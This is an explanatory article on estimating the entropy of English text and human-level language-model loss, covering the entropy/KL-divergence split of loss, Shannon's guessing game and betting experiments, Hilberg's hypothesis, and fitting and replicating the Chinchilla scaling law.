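# Estimating the entropy floor of text and human-level loss from language model scaling fits

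## What the entropy floor and human-level loss mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its loss is a score that falls as it gives more probability to the piece that actually comes next, so lower is better. Loss falls more and more slowly as developers train larger models on more text, and it must level off above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The entropy floor of a body of text is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on it. Human-level loss is less clearly defined. It can mean the loss a person would get when predicting the same text, or the loss at which a model writes as well as a person, and these two values are far apart.

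Most of the interest in these numbers comes from forecasting. Loss falls predictably with training compute, so a forecaster who knew the human-level loss could read the required compute off the curve and use it to estimate a cost and a date. In 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3, someone looked at its loss curves and asked on the forum LessWrong, *Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)*. The questioner worried that predicting internet text as well as a person does might require human-like general intelligence, in which case the curve could help predict when AI would reach it. If GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, there was much less reason for that worry.

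Matthew Barnett's *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021) extended the trend in benchmark losses down to an old estimate of the entropy of English, and projected a human-level language model in the mid-2020s. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) replaced the trend over time with a calculation in compute, aiming to find an upper bound on the training a model would need to match people on a task. Epoch AI, where they worked, later built that bound into a timeline forecast, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, with a warning that its output does not represent the authors' overall view. Calculating the bound requires knowing how far a model's loss is from the entropy floor.

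### Loss, entropy and the gap between them

Suppose that in some body of text, "She poured the" is followed by "tea" half the time, "milk" a quarter of the time and "paint" a quarter of the time. A predictor's loss on the next word is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that word. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a word given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and a word given probability 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits.

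| Next word | True probability | Cost to a perfect predictor | Probability from a worse predictor | Cost to the worse predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| milk | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| paint | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Average | | 1.5 bits | | 1.75 bits |

The averages weight the number of bits for each word by how often the word really occurs. The worse predictor's average of 1.75 bits is its cross-entropy loss. The perfect predictor's cross-entropy loss, 1.5 bits, is called the entropy of the next word. The difference of 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities.

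The same split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the predictor's. Adding and subtracting the same quantity gives

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The left side is the loss. The first term on the right is the entropy, which does not depend on q, so improving the predictor cannot change it. The second term is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. For running text, both terms are averaged over contexts, so the loss equals the entropy of the next token given the preceding text, plus the average KL divergence. (A token is the unit most models read and write, usually a word or part of one.) This identity is exact, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) stresses, and it holds for any model.

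A test measures only the sum of entropy and KL divergence. Neither part can be computed directly because nobody knows the true probabilities for English. A loss of 2 units could be 1.9 of entropy and 0.1 of KL divergence, or 1 of each. In the first case the model has little left to learn, while in the second it could still halve its loss.

### The scaling law

One way to separate the two parts is to train many models of different sizes, watch how the loss falls, and extrapolate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this at DeepMind with an equation that most later work has borrowed:

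L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers chose to make the equation match the losses they observed. An equation of this kind is called a scaling law. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and their sum is the reducible loss. E is the irreducible term, the loss that remains at infinite scale.

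From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information that natural logarithms give.) For their own large model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16. The predicted loss is therefore about 1.94, of which only an eighth is reducible. Halving both penalties would take about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens. Because training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), that means about 90 times the compute.

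These constants are illustrative. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that they fit the data poorly, so 1.69 is no longer a reliable estimate of the entropy floor.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) proposed, for images, video and text, that the irreducible loss E is the entropy of the data and the reducible loss is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. They noted that this requires an infinitely large model of the same type, with unlimited data and compute, to match the true distribution exactly. For language, they had no constant to interpret, because the best available scaling law was a pure power law in model size, which predicts that loss approaches zero as models grow. They wrote that they could not yet get a meaningful entropy estimate from it.

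### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The entropy rate is a property of the text source. It is the value that the entropy of the next symbol, given the previous symbols, approaches as the context grows without limit. Extending the context from 10 symbols to 100, or to 1,000, can never raise this entropy on average, because a predictor can ignore the extra symbols.

Models read a limited length of text, so their loss floor is the entropy at that context length, which may be much higher than the entropy rate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss of four models at increasing context lengths. On ordinary web text, it was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. A model's loss at a given context length is only an upper bound on the entropy there, a point that *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics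 of natural language* (2026) also relies on, so a falling loss does not strictly prove that the entropy is falling. But Scheibner and colleagues also found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart directly in the raw text, without using a model. They leave open the possibility that the entropy rate is zero.

Even in Hoffmann and colleagues' own derivation, the irreducible term E in the equation stands for the best loss available to a predictor that sees text up to a maximum sequence length. It therefore estimates the floor for that length of context and for their mixture of web pages, books, news and code. It may not be a good estimate. Barnett announced the 2023 method in a forum post, and a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, objected that E need have nothing to do with the entropy of natural text. On this view, E is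 only the loss that one architecture, under one training regime, approaches on one dataset.

The objection is correct but incomplete. If a type of model has a blind spot that scale can't fix, its losses will level off above the floor. But E can also be too low, because it is an extrapolation. A curve can fit every finite run and still approach a limit below the floor. The law without a constant in Henighan and colleagues' paper is the extreme case. Its limit is a loss of zero, which would mean that a page or two of context determines every following word.

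*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) defines human prediction loss the same way as a model's loss, as the average negative logarithm of the probability a person gives to the token that comes next. By the identity above, this equals the entropy plus the person's own KL divergence, so it cannot be lower than the entropy floor for the same text and context. In practice it is well above the floor. In the paper's experiments, people predicted web text worse than language models that were small even by 2022 standards.

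A language model can predict web text better than people can, even though people wrote it, because no single person wrote all of it. A reader who lands on a stray page does not know the author's habits, the town in the story or the brand of the camera, and has to spread probability over the possibilities. Shlegeris and colleagues add that writing and predicting are different tasks, since a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor needs a good probability for every plausible one, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. A model that predicts better than people may therefore still write worse than they do.

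Neither the floor nor the human prediction loss is an obvious threshold for "human-level" when the concern is what a model can do. Barnett's 2021 post used the floor, defining human-level as a KL divergence of zero, while conceding that such a model would technically be superhuman. Two years later, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (transformative AI) dropped that definition. Under the scaling law, loss reaches E only with infinite compute, so no model could ever qualify as human-level. Barnett moved the threshold to slightly above E, where a judge can no longer reliably tell the model's text from human text.

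### Converting between units

Researchers report loss in nats or bits, and per token, per character or per byte. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one character of plain English text. The figure of 1.69 is in nats per token, so it can't be compared directly with Claude Shannon's classic estimate for English of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

The conversion takes two steps. One nat is 1.443 bits, so 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token. A token covers four to five characters of ordinary English. Dividing by 4 gives 0.61 bits per character and dividing by 5 gives 0.49, so the fitted term corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character, at or just below the bottom of Shannon's range. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule:

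bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. As a rough check, the predicted loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 nats per token, converts to between 0.56 and 0.70, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.667 bits per byte on a collection of ordinary web pages.

The number of characters per token is the least reliable part of converting a fitted E. Using the tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.79 characters per token on web text and 3.93 on poetry. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large training dataset, reports that the ratio is lowest for code, mathematics and languages other than English. Borrowing a ratio from elsewhere can easily shift the answer by a fifth, so it is better to count tokens and bytes on the text used for the fit.

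Losses per token from different tokenizers are not comparable. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same passage differently. Suppose two models make identical predictions on a 1,000-byte passage, each with a total loss of 600 bits. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 2.4 bits per token. If the other's cuts it into 200 longer tokens, its loss is 3.0 bits per token, which is 25% higher even though the models predict equally well. Both models have a loss of 0.6 bits per byte.

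Bits per byte is also flawed, because longer tokens improve a model's score before any training. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, such a model scores 8 bits per byte. With 50,000 tokens averaging 4.5 bytes each, it scores 15.6 bits per token but only about 3.5 bits per byte. This matters a great deal for ranking tokenizers but much less for estimating a floor, because, as the paper also shows, only the true distribution gets the best score in bits per byte, and the same predictions get the same score under any tokenizer.

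Floors from different studies can then at least be expressed in the same unit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. This floor is much closer to the 1.69 nats per token estimate when both are converted to bits per byte, at 0.46 compared with 0.5 to 0.6.

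Converting losses to the same units does not correct for differences in the text they were measured on. The question in the 2020 forum thread drew two opposite answers. One commenter converted GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token to 0.62 bits per character and concluded that GPT-3 was already superhuman, because a published range for people was 0.65 to 1.10. Another answer cited perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, and put people well ahead, at 12 to GPT-3's 20.5, but these two figures came from different collections of text.

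## Measuring the entropy of English directly

The oldest estimates of the entropy of English predate scaling laws by decades. To estimate it directly, researchers ask people to predict real text, or they measure how well a program predicts or compresses it. All of these methods give an upper limit on the entropy. The guessing game, one of the methods that use human predictions, also gives a lower limit.

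### Shannon's guessing game

The obvious way to measure the entropy of English is to count how often sequences of characters occur. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, and got 4.03 bits per character from letter frequencies alone. Counting pairs of characters lowered this to 3.32 bits, and counting triples lowered it to 3.1. He had no tables for longer sequences, and better tables would have helped only a little, because there are about 200 trillion possible sequences of ten characters and most of those that make sense never appear in any sample.

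Shannon got around this by using a fluent reader's knowledge of the language. The reader sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character until they get it right, then moves on to the one after. The experimenter records only how many guesses each character took. In one passage of 102 characters, the reader got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for another 8.

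This list of numbers contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same situation. Given only the list, the twin could recover the whole text by writing down their first guess wherever the list has a 1, their third guess wherever it has a 3, and so on. The entropy of the numbers therefore equals the entropy of the text, and the numbers are easier to analyse because most of them are 1.

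For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The reader guessed the first 15 characters of each, using a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. In a further test, the reader had 100 characters of context and got 80 of 100 first guesses right.

### From guess counts to bounds

Write q₁ for the share of characters that the reader gets on the first guess, q₂ for the share on the second, and so on. If F is the entropy of the next character at that length of context, Shannon's bounds are

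Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A language with only three letters can show where they come from. Suppose the reader is right on the first guess 70% of the time, on the second 20% and on the third 10%.

The upper bound is the entropy the guess numbers would have if each were independent of the ones before it, which is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.16 bits. Any pattern in the numbers, such as long runs of 1s towards the ends of words, would make them more predictable and lower the entropy.

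For the lower bound, consider a language in which the uncertainty is as concentrated as possible:

| Share of contexts | Possible next letters | Entropy | Right on guess 1 | Right on guess 2 | Right on guess 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One, certain | 0 bits | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Two, equally likely | 1 bit | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | Three, equally likely | 1.58 bits | 10% | 10% | 10% |
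| All | | 0.68 bits on average | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The reader's record is the same as before, but the entropy is only 0.68 bits. Shannon proved that no language with this record can have a lower entropy. The probabilities in any context, sorted from largest to smallest, can be sliced into flat layers like the rows of the table, and mixing layers never reduces entropy. In the formula, i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) is the share of the layer with i equally likely letters, and log₂ i is its entropy.

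With no context, Shannon's data gave a lower bound of 3.19 bits per character and an upper bound of 4.03. The bounds fell to 1.2 and 2.1 with 14 known characters, and to 0.6 and 1.3 with 100. The sample was small, and the upper bound is visibly noisy. It rises from 2.2 bits with five known characters to 2.8 with six, then falls to 1.8 with seven, although extra context cannot really make the next character harder to predict.

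The upper bound holds for any reader, but the proof of the lower bound assumes a reader who always guesses in order of true probability. A person who gets the order wrong needs more guesses, which can push the calculated lower bound above the real entropy. Shannon answered that the lower bound equals the entropy only when the possible next letters in each context are equally likely, which is never true of real text. Even with ideal guessing, the bound would therefore fall below the entropy, and rough calculations suggested that this gap more than offsets human error.

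*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* tests how close the bounds from Shannon's game are to the guesser's actual loss. It replaces the human reader with a compression program, whose loss is known, and uses Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* as the text. For the full novel, the guess counts gave bounds of 1.42 and 2.45 bits, and the program's loss was 2.06 bits, 62% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. For the first 10,000 characters, it was 91% of the way. If the same proportions held for Shannon's reader, the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits would narrow to between 1.0 and 1.2. That narrower range would be for the reader's prediction loss, which is only an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

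### Betting instead of guessing

Guess counts don't record how confident the reader was. Someone who is 99% sure that "u" follows "q" and someone who is 40% sure of the next letter both score a 1 if they are right. The two bounds therefore never meet, however much data the experimenter collects. Cover and King (1978) fixed this in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English* by having people bet on the next letter.

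The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the 27 characters. The stake on the character that comes next pays 27 times its value, and the gambler loses the other stakes. If the winning stake was a fraction b of the capital, the capital grows by a factor of 27b. After n characters it has reached Sₙ, and

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ = −(1/n) Σ log₂ b

The left side is Cover and King's entropy estimate. The right side is the cross-entropy loss of a predictor that uses the gambler's stakes as its probabilities, so the experiment measures a person's loss in the same way as a language model's. At a loss of 1.3 bits per character, the gambler's capital grows about elevenfold with each character.

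Betting also gives people a reason to be honest about their confidence, because in the long run capital grows fastest when the stakes match the true probabilities. The growth rate falls short of the maximum by exactly the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the stakes. The entropy estimate therefore converges on the true entropy if the bettor knows the true probabilities, and on a higher value otherwise.

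Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per character. They noted that this agrees well with Shannon, though the match is with his upper bound. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) give the breakdown in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography, with individual results from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Pooling their bets gave 1.25. Each of them took around five hours, which made the method impractical for long passages. Two others bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30.

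### What a larger sample changed

Ren and colleagues report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated his experiment with 683 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected 172,954 character predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tried the betting version, but most people quit before finishing.

The share of correct first guesses rose steadily with context, to nearly 80% at 100 characters, close to what Shannon had found. In an experiment from the 1990s, guesses had not improved beyond 32 characters. The lowest upper bound measured directly was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character of a sentence. Too few people were still guessing beyond that point, because each had a fixed number of guesses per sentence.

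Ren and colleagues had enough data to check what a smaller experiment would have found. They drew random subsets of the guessing sessions and estimated the entropy from each one, extrapolating to unlimited context. Subsets of 100 sessions gave an average of 1.34 bits, with the middle 90% between 1.12 and 1.47. Subsets of 1,000 averaged 1.41, with a range of 1.38 to 1.44. Small samples give low as well as noisy estimates because they tend to miss the rare characters that take fifteen or twenty guesses. Shannon had 100 observations at each context length, so his upper bound of 1.3 bits may well be somewhat too low.

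People quote a different figure from this experiment, 1.22 bits. Ren and colleagues reasoned that entropy is about the best possible prediction, so they kept only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. The reasoning is sound, but a session can have a low count because the sentence was easy or the guesses were lucky, as well as because the person was good. The 1.41 figure is a safer estimate of how well typical participants predicted that text.

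### Any predictor gives an upper bound

The loss of any predictor, human or not, is an upper bound on the entropy, because KL divergence is never negative.

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, applied this method at IBM with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They trained it on 583 million words of news, parliamentary proceedings, office mail and encyclopedias, and tested it on the Brown Corpus, a million words of varied prose published in 1961. The loss was 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 came from predicting the words and most of the rest from spelling out words that weren't in the model's vocabulary. This bound is looser than the ones from human subjects, but it was measured on almost 6 million characters of text and covers all 95 printable characters, while the earlier estimates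 used a few hundred characters of simplified text. Brown and colleagues called their model "almost moronic" from a linguist's point of view and expected others to beat it.

The bound is valid only if the model has not seen the test text. A model that had memorised the Brown Corpus would have zero loss on it. Brown and colleagues point out that subtler leaks also count, such as restricting the model to characters that occur in the test. This condition was easy to meet in 1992 but is much harder to meet with models trained on a large part of the web. Partly for this reason, Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles in their test texts, because they could compare the articles' dates with the models' training cutoffs.

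An upper bound also doesn't show how far below it the entropy lies. In *Entropy Estimates for the Irish Language*, Palada and Malone ran six file compressors on a string of a million 0s and 1s that marks which odd numbers are prime. A short program can print the entire string, so its entropy per character is practically zero. The best three compressors needed 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 bits per character, about the same as for a random string with as many 1s. Their results were close because they all missed the same pattern. Agreement between language models is similarly suspect, since most of them share an architecture and much of their training data.

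### Why a model's own entropy is no substitute

The entropy of a language model's prediction, which can be calculated without looking at what comes next, measures only how confident the model is. It is not the entropy of the text, even though it seems to leave out the KL divergence.

In the previous section's example, "tea" follows half the time, and "milk" and "paint" a quarter of the time each, so the true entropy is 1.5 bits. An overconfident predictor that gives "tea" 90% and the others 5% each has an entropy of only 0.57 bits, but its loss is 2.24 bits. If a predictor spreads its probabilities too evenly, its own entropy is too high. A predictor's entropy can also match the true entropy when its predictions are wrong. The worse predictor in that section's table, which gave "paint" a half, has an entropy of exactly 1.5 bits but a loss of 1.75.

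Scheibner and colleagues calculated the average entropy of the predictions and the loss for four models. In three of them, the two were close at long contexts. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B, the entropy was consistently lower. Using that entropy as the estimate would give a lower floor for the same text, even though Qwen3's loss was about the same as the other models'.

Measuring entropy on text the model has written is even worse. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that models' entropy over their own output does not match their loss on human text. As the generated text gets longer, errors accumulate, so the entropy per step rises and the quality falls. The mismatch is barely smaller in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with 0.5 billion. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, found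 a related difference in long texts by GPT models. How entropy grows with passage length depends on the model's size in these texts, whereas in human novels the growth pattern is stable on average.

### Longer contexts and other kinds of text

Human guessers run out of patience after a hundred characters or so. The curves from Scheibner and colleagues are new because they come from language models, which can keep predicting beyond that point. Besides Qwen3 8B, they used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. Their main test used 30,000 long documents from C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

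At 100 characters of context, the losses are within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. With less context the models differ noticeably, but beyond 1,000 characters three of the four have almost identical losses. The fourth, a home-made model trained on at least a hundred times less data, does a little worse. At 10,000 characters the web-text curves are still falling, and the loss on some of the collections is under half a bit per character.

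About half of the late decline comes from tokens that become almost certain once the model has enough context, and the other half comes from a slight improvement on all other tokens. In the in-house model, loss at short contexts settled early in training, while loss at long contexts kept falling slowly. The long-context end of the curve is therefore probably the furthest above the true entropy.

The web curve doesn't separate the effect of longer context from the effect of later position in the document, because every string starts within 100 characters of the beginning of its document. If web pages get more repetitive towards the end, some of the decline would come from that and not from the extra context. The Wikipedia test partly separates the two by cutting long articles into several strings. Its curve also falls, but more slowly.

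Poetry's loss, by contrast, is clearly higher at every length and seems to reach a real plateau. Shannon noticed that his readers found poetry, newspapers and scientific writing harder to predict than ordinary literary prose. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, found the same order with recent models: children's stories are the most predictable, then fiction, then poetry. On 925 stories from Reddit, Llama 3.3 70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 0.9 bits per character. Chinchilla, a much older model of the same size, scored 0.667 on web pages.

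Legal text is at the other end. The best compressor that Palada and Malone tried used 1.20 bits per character on the EU's data protection regulation and 1.53 on the King James Bible. The choice of text can thus change an estimate by more than a quarter, far more than good models disagree on the same text. Part of the difference may come from the models. Scheibner and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether a genre is really harder to predict or just less common in the training data.

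### Whether the entropy falls to zero

Shannon's estimates seemed to him to be approaching a plateau at about 100 characters. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted them in 1990 and disagreed. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), Hilberg saw a dozen points on a "straightish line" and conjectured that the total entropy of a text grows in proportion to the square root of its length. A text four times as long would then contain only twice the information, and the entropy of each additional character would shrink towards zero.

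The modern version of the conjecture is more cautious. If H(n) is the total entropy of n characters,

H(n) = hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1

The entropy of the next character is then roughly h + βAn^(β−1). The second term shrinks toward zero as the context grows, leaving h, the entropy rate. Hilberg's original claim is the special case with h = 0 and β = 0.5. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) says that claim is now considered too strong and keeps a positive h, while Tanaka-Ishii still treats the value of h as an open question.

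At least the square root in Hilberg's curve looks wrong. Starting from 1.3 bits at 100 characters, the curve would reach 0.13 bits at 10,000, but Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline than the early data suggested. Their losses are upper bounds, so they can't refute the curve, but compression experiments also suggest a slower decline. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, cites an estimate for β of about 0.8, stable across languages and across collections of billions of words. With β = 0.8 and an entropy rate of zero, 1.3 bits at 100 characters becomes 0.52 at 10,000. Reaching 0.1 bits would take some 37 million characters of context, or about 60 long novels, so a curve that approaches zero can look very much like one that approaches 0.3.

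Long-range correlations don't show whether the entropy rate is zero either. *L$^2$M* (2025) studies how much information the first half of a text carries about the second, which is the sum of the two halves' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. The term hn contributes hn/2 to each half and hn to the whole, so it cancels. Two languages with the same β therefore have the same dependence between their halves, even if only one has an entropy rate of zero.

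Dębowski's 2025 paper includes a toy language, the Santa Fe process, in which both parts of the formula are easy to see. Each statement gives the number of a fact and its value, 0 or 1. Coin flips set the values in advance, and they never change. A fact's value adds one bit of information the first time it comes up and none after that. If a few facts come up often and infinitely many others come up rarely, new ones keep appearing at an ever slower rate, which produces the An^β term. The choice of which fact comes up next is always random, so h is above zero. Something similar could easily be true of English, where a reader gradually learns what a text is about but never knows exactly what the author will mention next.

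Dębowski uses this kind of reasoning to derive the scaling laws of language models from word frequencies. Very roughly, a larger training set or model captures more of the rare facts, so loss approaches h as a power law. With β = 0.8, formulas from earlier work on the same toy language predict exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had 0.28 and 0.34, which are not very close to the predictions, though the data exponent is the smaller one in both cases. The theory explains why loss approaches h as a power law but doesn't give a value for h.

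Even the shape of the growth is in some doubt. Tanaka-Ishii used repeated passages in novels and a related measure of entropy to compare the power law with a slower form of growth, a power of the logarithm of the length. The logarithmic form often fitted as well or better. The fits leave out hn because it can't be reliably separated from the rest at the lengths available. Ren and colleagues had the same problem with human guessers. A curve with no entropy rate fits the guessers' results up to 70 characters reasonably well.

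A model's floor depends on its context length. On the illustrative curve with β = 0.8 and h = 0, the floor would be about 0.45 bits per character at 4,096 tokens and 0.15 at a million. An estimate of the floor is therefore ambiguous without a context length.

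## Fitting the irreducible term to training runs

The direct methods mostly give upper bounds on the entropy. The irreducible term of a scaling law instead estimates the entropy floor itself, but a small fitting error can shift the estimate.

### How the constant got into the equation

The first well-known scaling laws for language models had no irreducible term. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and fitted pure power laws. Their law for model size predicts that each doubling of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, however large the model already is. They saw no sign of the loss levelling off in their data, but wrote that it eventually must because language has non-zero entropy.

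Kaplan and colleagues also guessed where the loss would stop following its trend. In their fits, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is the training compute. They had also found that extra compute was best used mostly to train larger models. The training data therefore grew slowly, and the lowest loss that this much data allowed fell only as about C^−0.03. The two trends cross at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.7 nats per token, and beyond that point the first predicts a lower loss than the data allows. They suggested that 1.7 nats per token might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

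This is very close to the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues published two years later, but the agreement means little because Kaplan and colleagues warned that their numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Changing the compute at the crossing by that factor gives losses from about 1.5 to 1.9. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that data should grow about as fast as model size, which removes most of the conflict between the two trends.

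Henighan and colleagues added the constant later in 2020, and it worked well for images. At 16 by 16 pixels, the trend in compute gave an irreducible loss of 2,023 nats per image, close to the 2,013 from the trend in dataset size. For mathematics problems, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per token from the trend in model size and 0.14 from the trend in compute. Neither can be the true entropy of the answer, which is zero because the answer follows from the question. This case is unusual, because the test problems were harder than those in the training data and one training setting may have distorted the compute trend.

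### The standard procedure

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their equation, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, using a method known as Chinchilla Approach 3, which is still the usual one.

Estimating the irreducible term E requires training runs that vary both model size and token count. If every run used the same number of tokens, the data term B/D^β would be constant, and no fit could separate it from E. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of about 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. In another, they varied the model size at nine fixed amounts of compute.

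Each run also needs its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. It usually falls during a run, and the final loss is lowest if the learning rate finishes falling when the data runs out. Recording losses at several points in one long run would take less compute, but those losses are higher than the final losses of runs scheduled to end at those points. A fit to them exaggerates how much having less data raises the loss.

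The loss should be measured on text the model has not trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps. This is valid if a run never repeats its data, because each batch is still new to the model when its loss is computed.

The rest is numerical. The researcher looks for the values of E, A, B, α and β that minimise

Σ Huber(log L̂(Nᵢ, Dᵢ) − log Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the measured loss of run i and L̂ is the equation's prediction. Taking logarithms turns each error into roughly a percentage, so a 1% miss counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. The Huber function grows with the square of an error while the error is small, and only in proportion to it beyond a threshold, here 0.1%. A run that misses by 10% then counts about ten times as much as one that misses by 1%. With squared errors it would count a hundred times as much, and a few failed runs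 could bend the whole curve. When Hoffmann and colleagues raised the threshold, the equation followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs badly.

No formula gives the minimum directly, so Hoffmann and colleagues searched for it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that starts from a guess and adjusts it until the fit stops improving. There may be several local minima, and the one nearest the guess is not always the lowest, so they ran the search from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. They searched over the logarithms of E, A and B, which keeps all three positive and brings their sizes closer together.

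Most researchers estimate the uncertainty in E with a bootstrap. They resample the runs with replacement and refit the equation many times, and the spread of the fitted values gives the standard error of E. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) uses 1,000 such samples and repeats the search from every starting point for each one.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50.

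### The Chinchilla fit and its replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI checked the 2022 fit using a figure from the original paper. Each dot in the figure is a run, with its position giving the model size and compute and its colour giving the loss. They read the positions and colours from the image file and recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and fitted the other 240 with the same threshold and starting points as the original fit.

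The two equations are:

Hoffmann and colleagues: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Replication: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The new E has a standard error of 0.03, so the old value is about four standard errors below it. At four to five characters per token, 1.8172 nats per token is 0.52 to 0.66 bits per character. The fivefold change in B matters less than its size suggests, because B is the penalty for training on a single token, so a slight change in the exponent changes it a lot. B also has a standard error of 1,293.

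Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, confirmed that the team's main mistake was averaging the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging does not change the best-fitting constants, but it makes the loss hundreds of times smaller. As a result, the optimiser's progress fell below its preset stopping threshold before it reached the minimum.

The second fault was rounding the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file. Using 0.28 instead of 0.2849 makes the data penalty about 13% larger on a dataset of 10¹¹ tokens. Rounding explains most of the published equation's poor fit to the data, but it hardly affects E, which is low because of the early stopping.

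Early stopping also explains the paper's narrow error bars. In the fitted equation, the best model size for a given amount of compute grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The published 80% interval for a runs from 0.454 to 0.455, and the replication's is about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. In the original bootstrap, as in the main fit, the optimiser kept stopping near its starting values, so the refits gave similar results and the interval was narrow even though the fit had failed.

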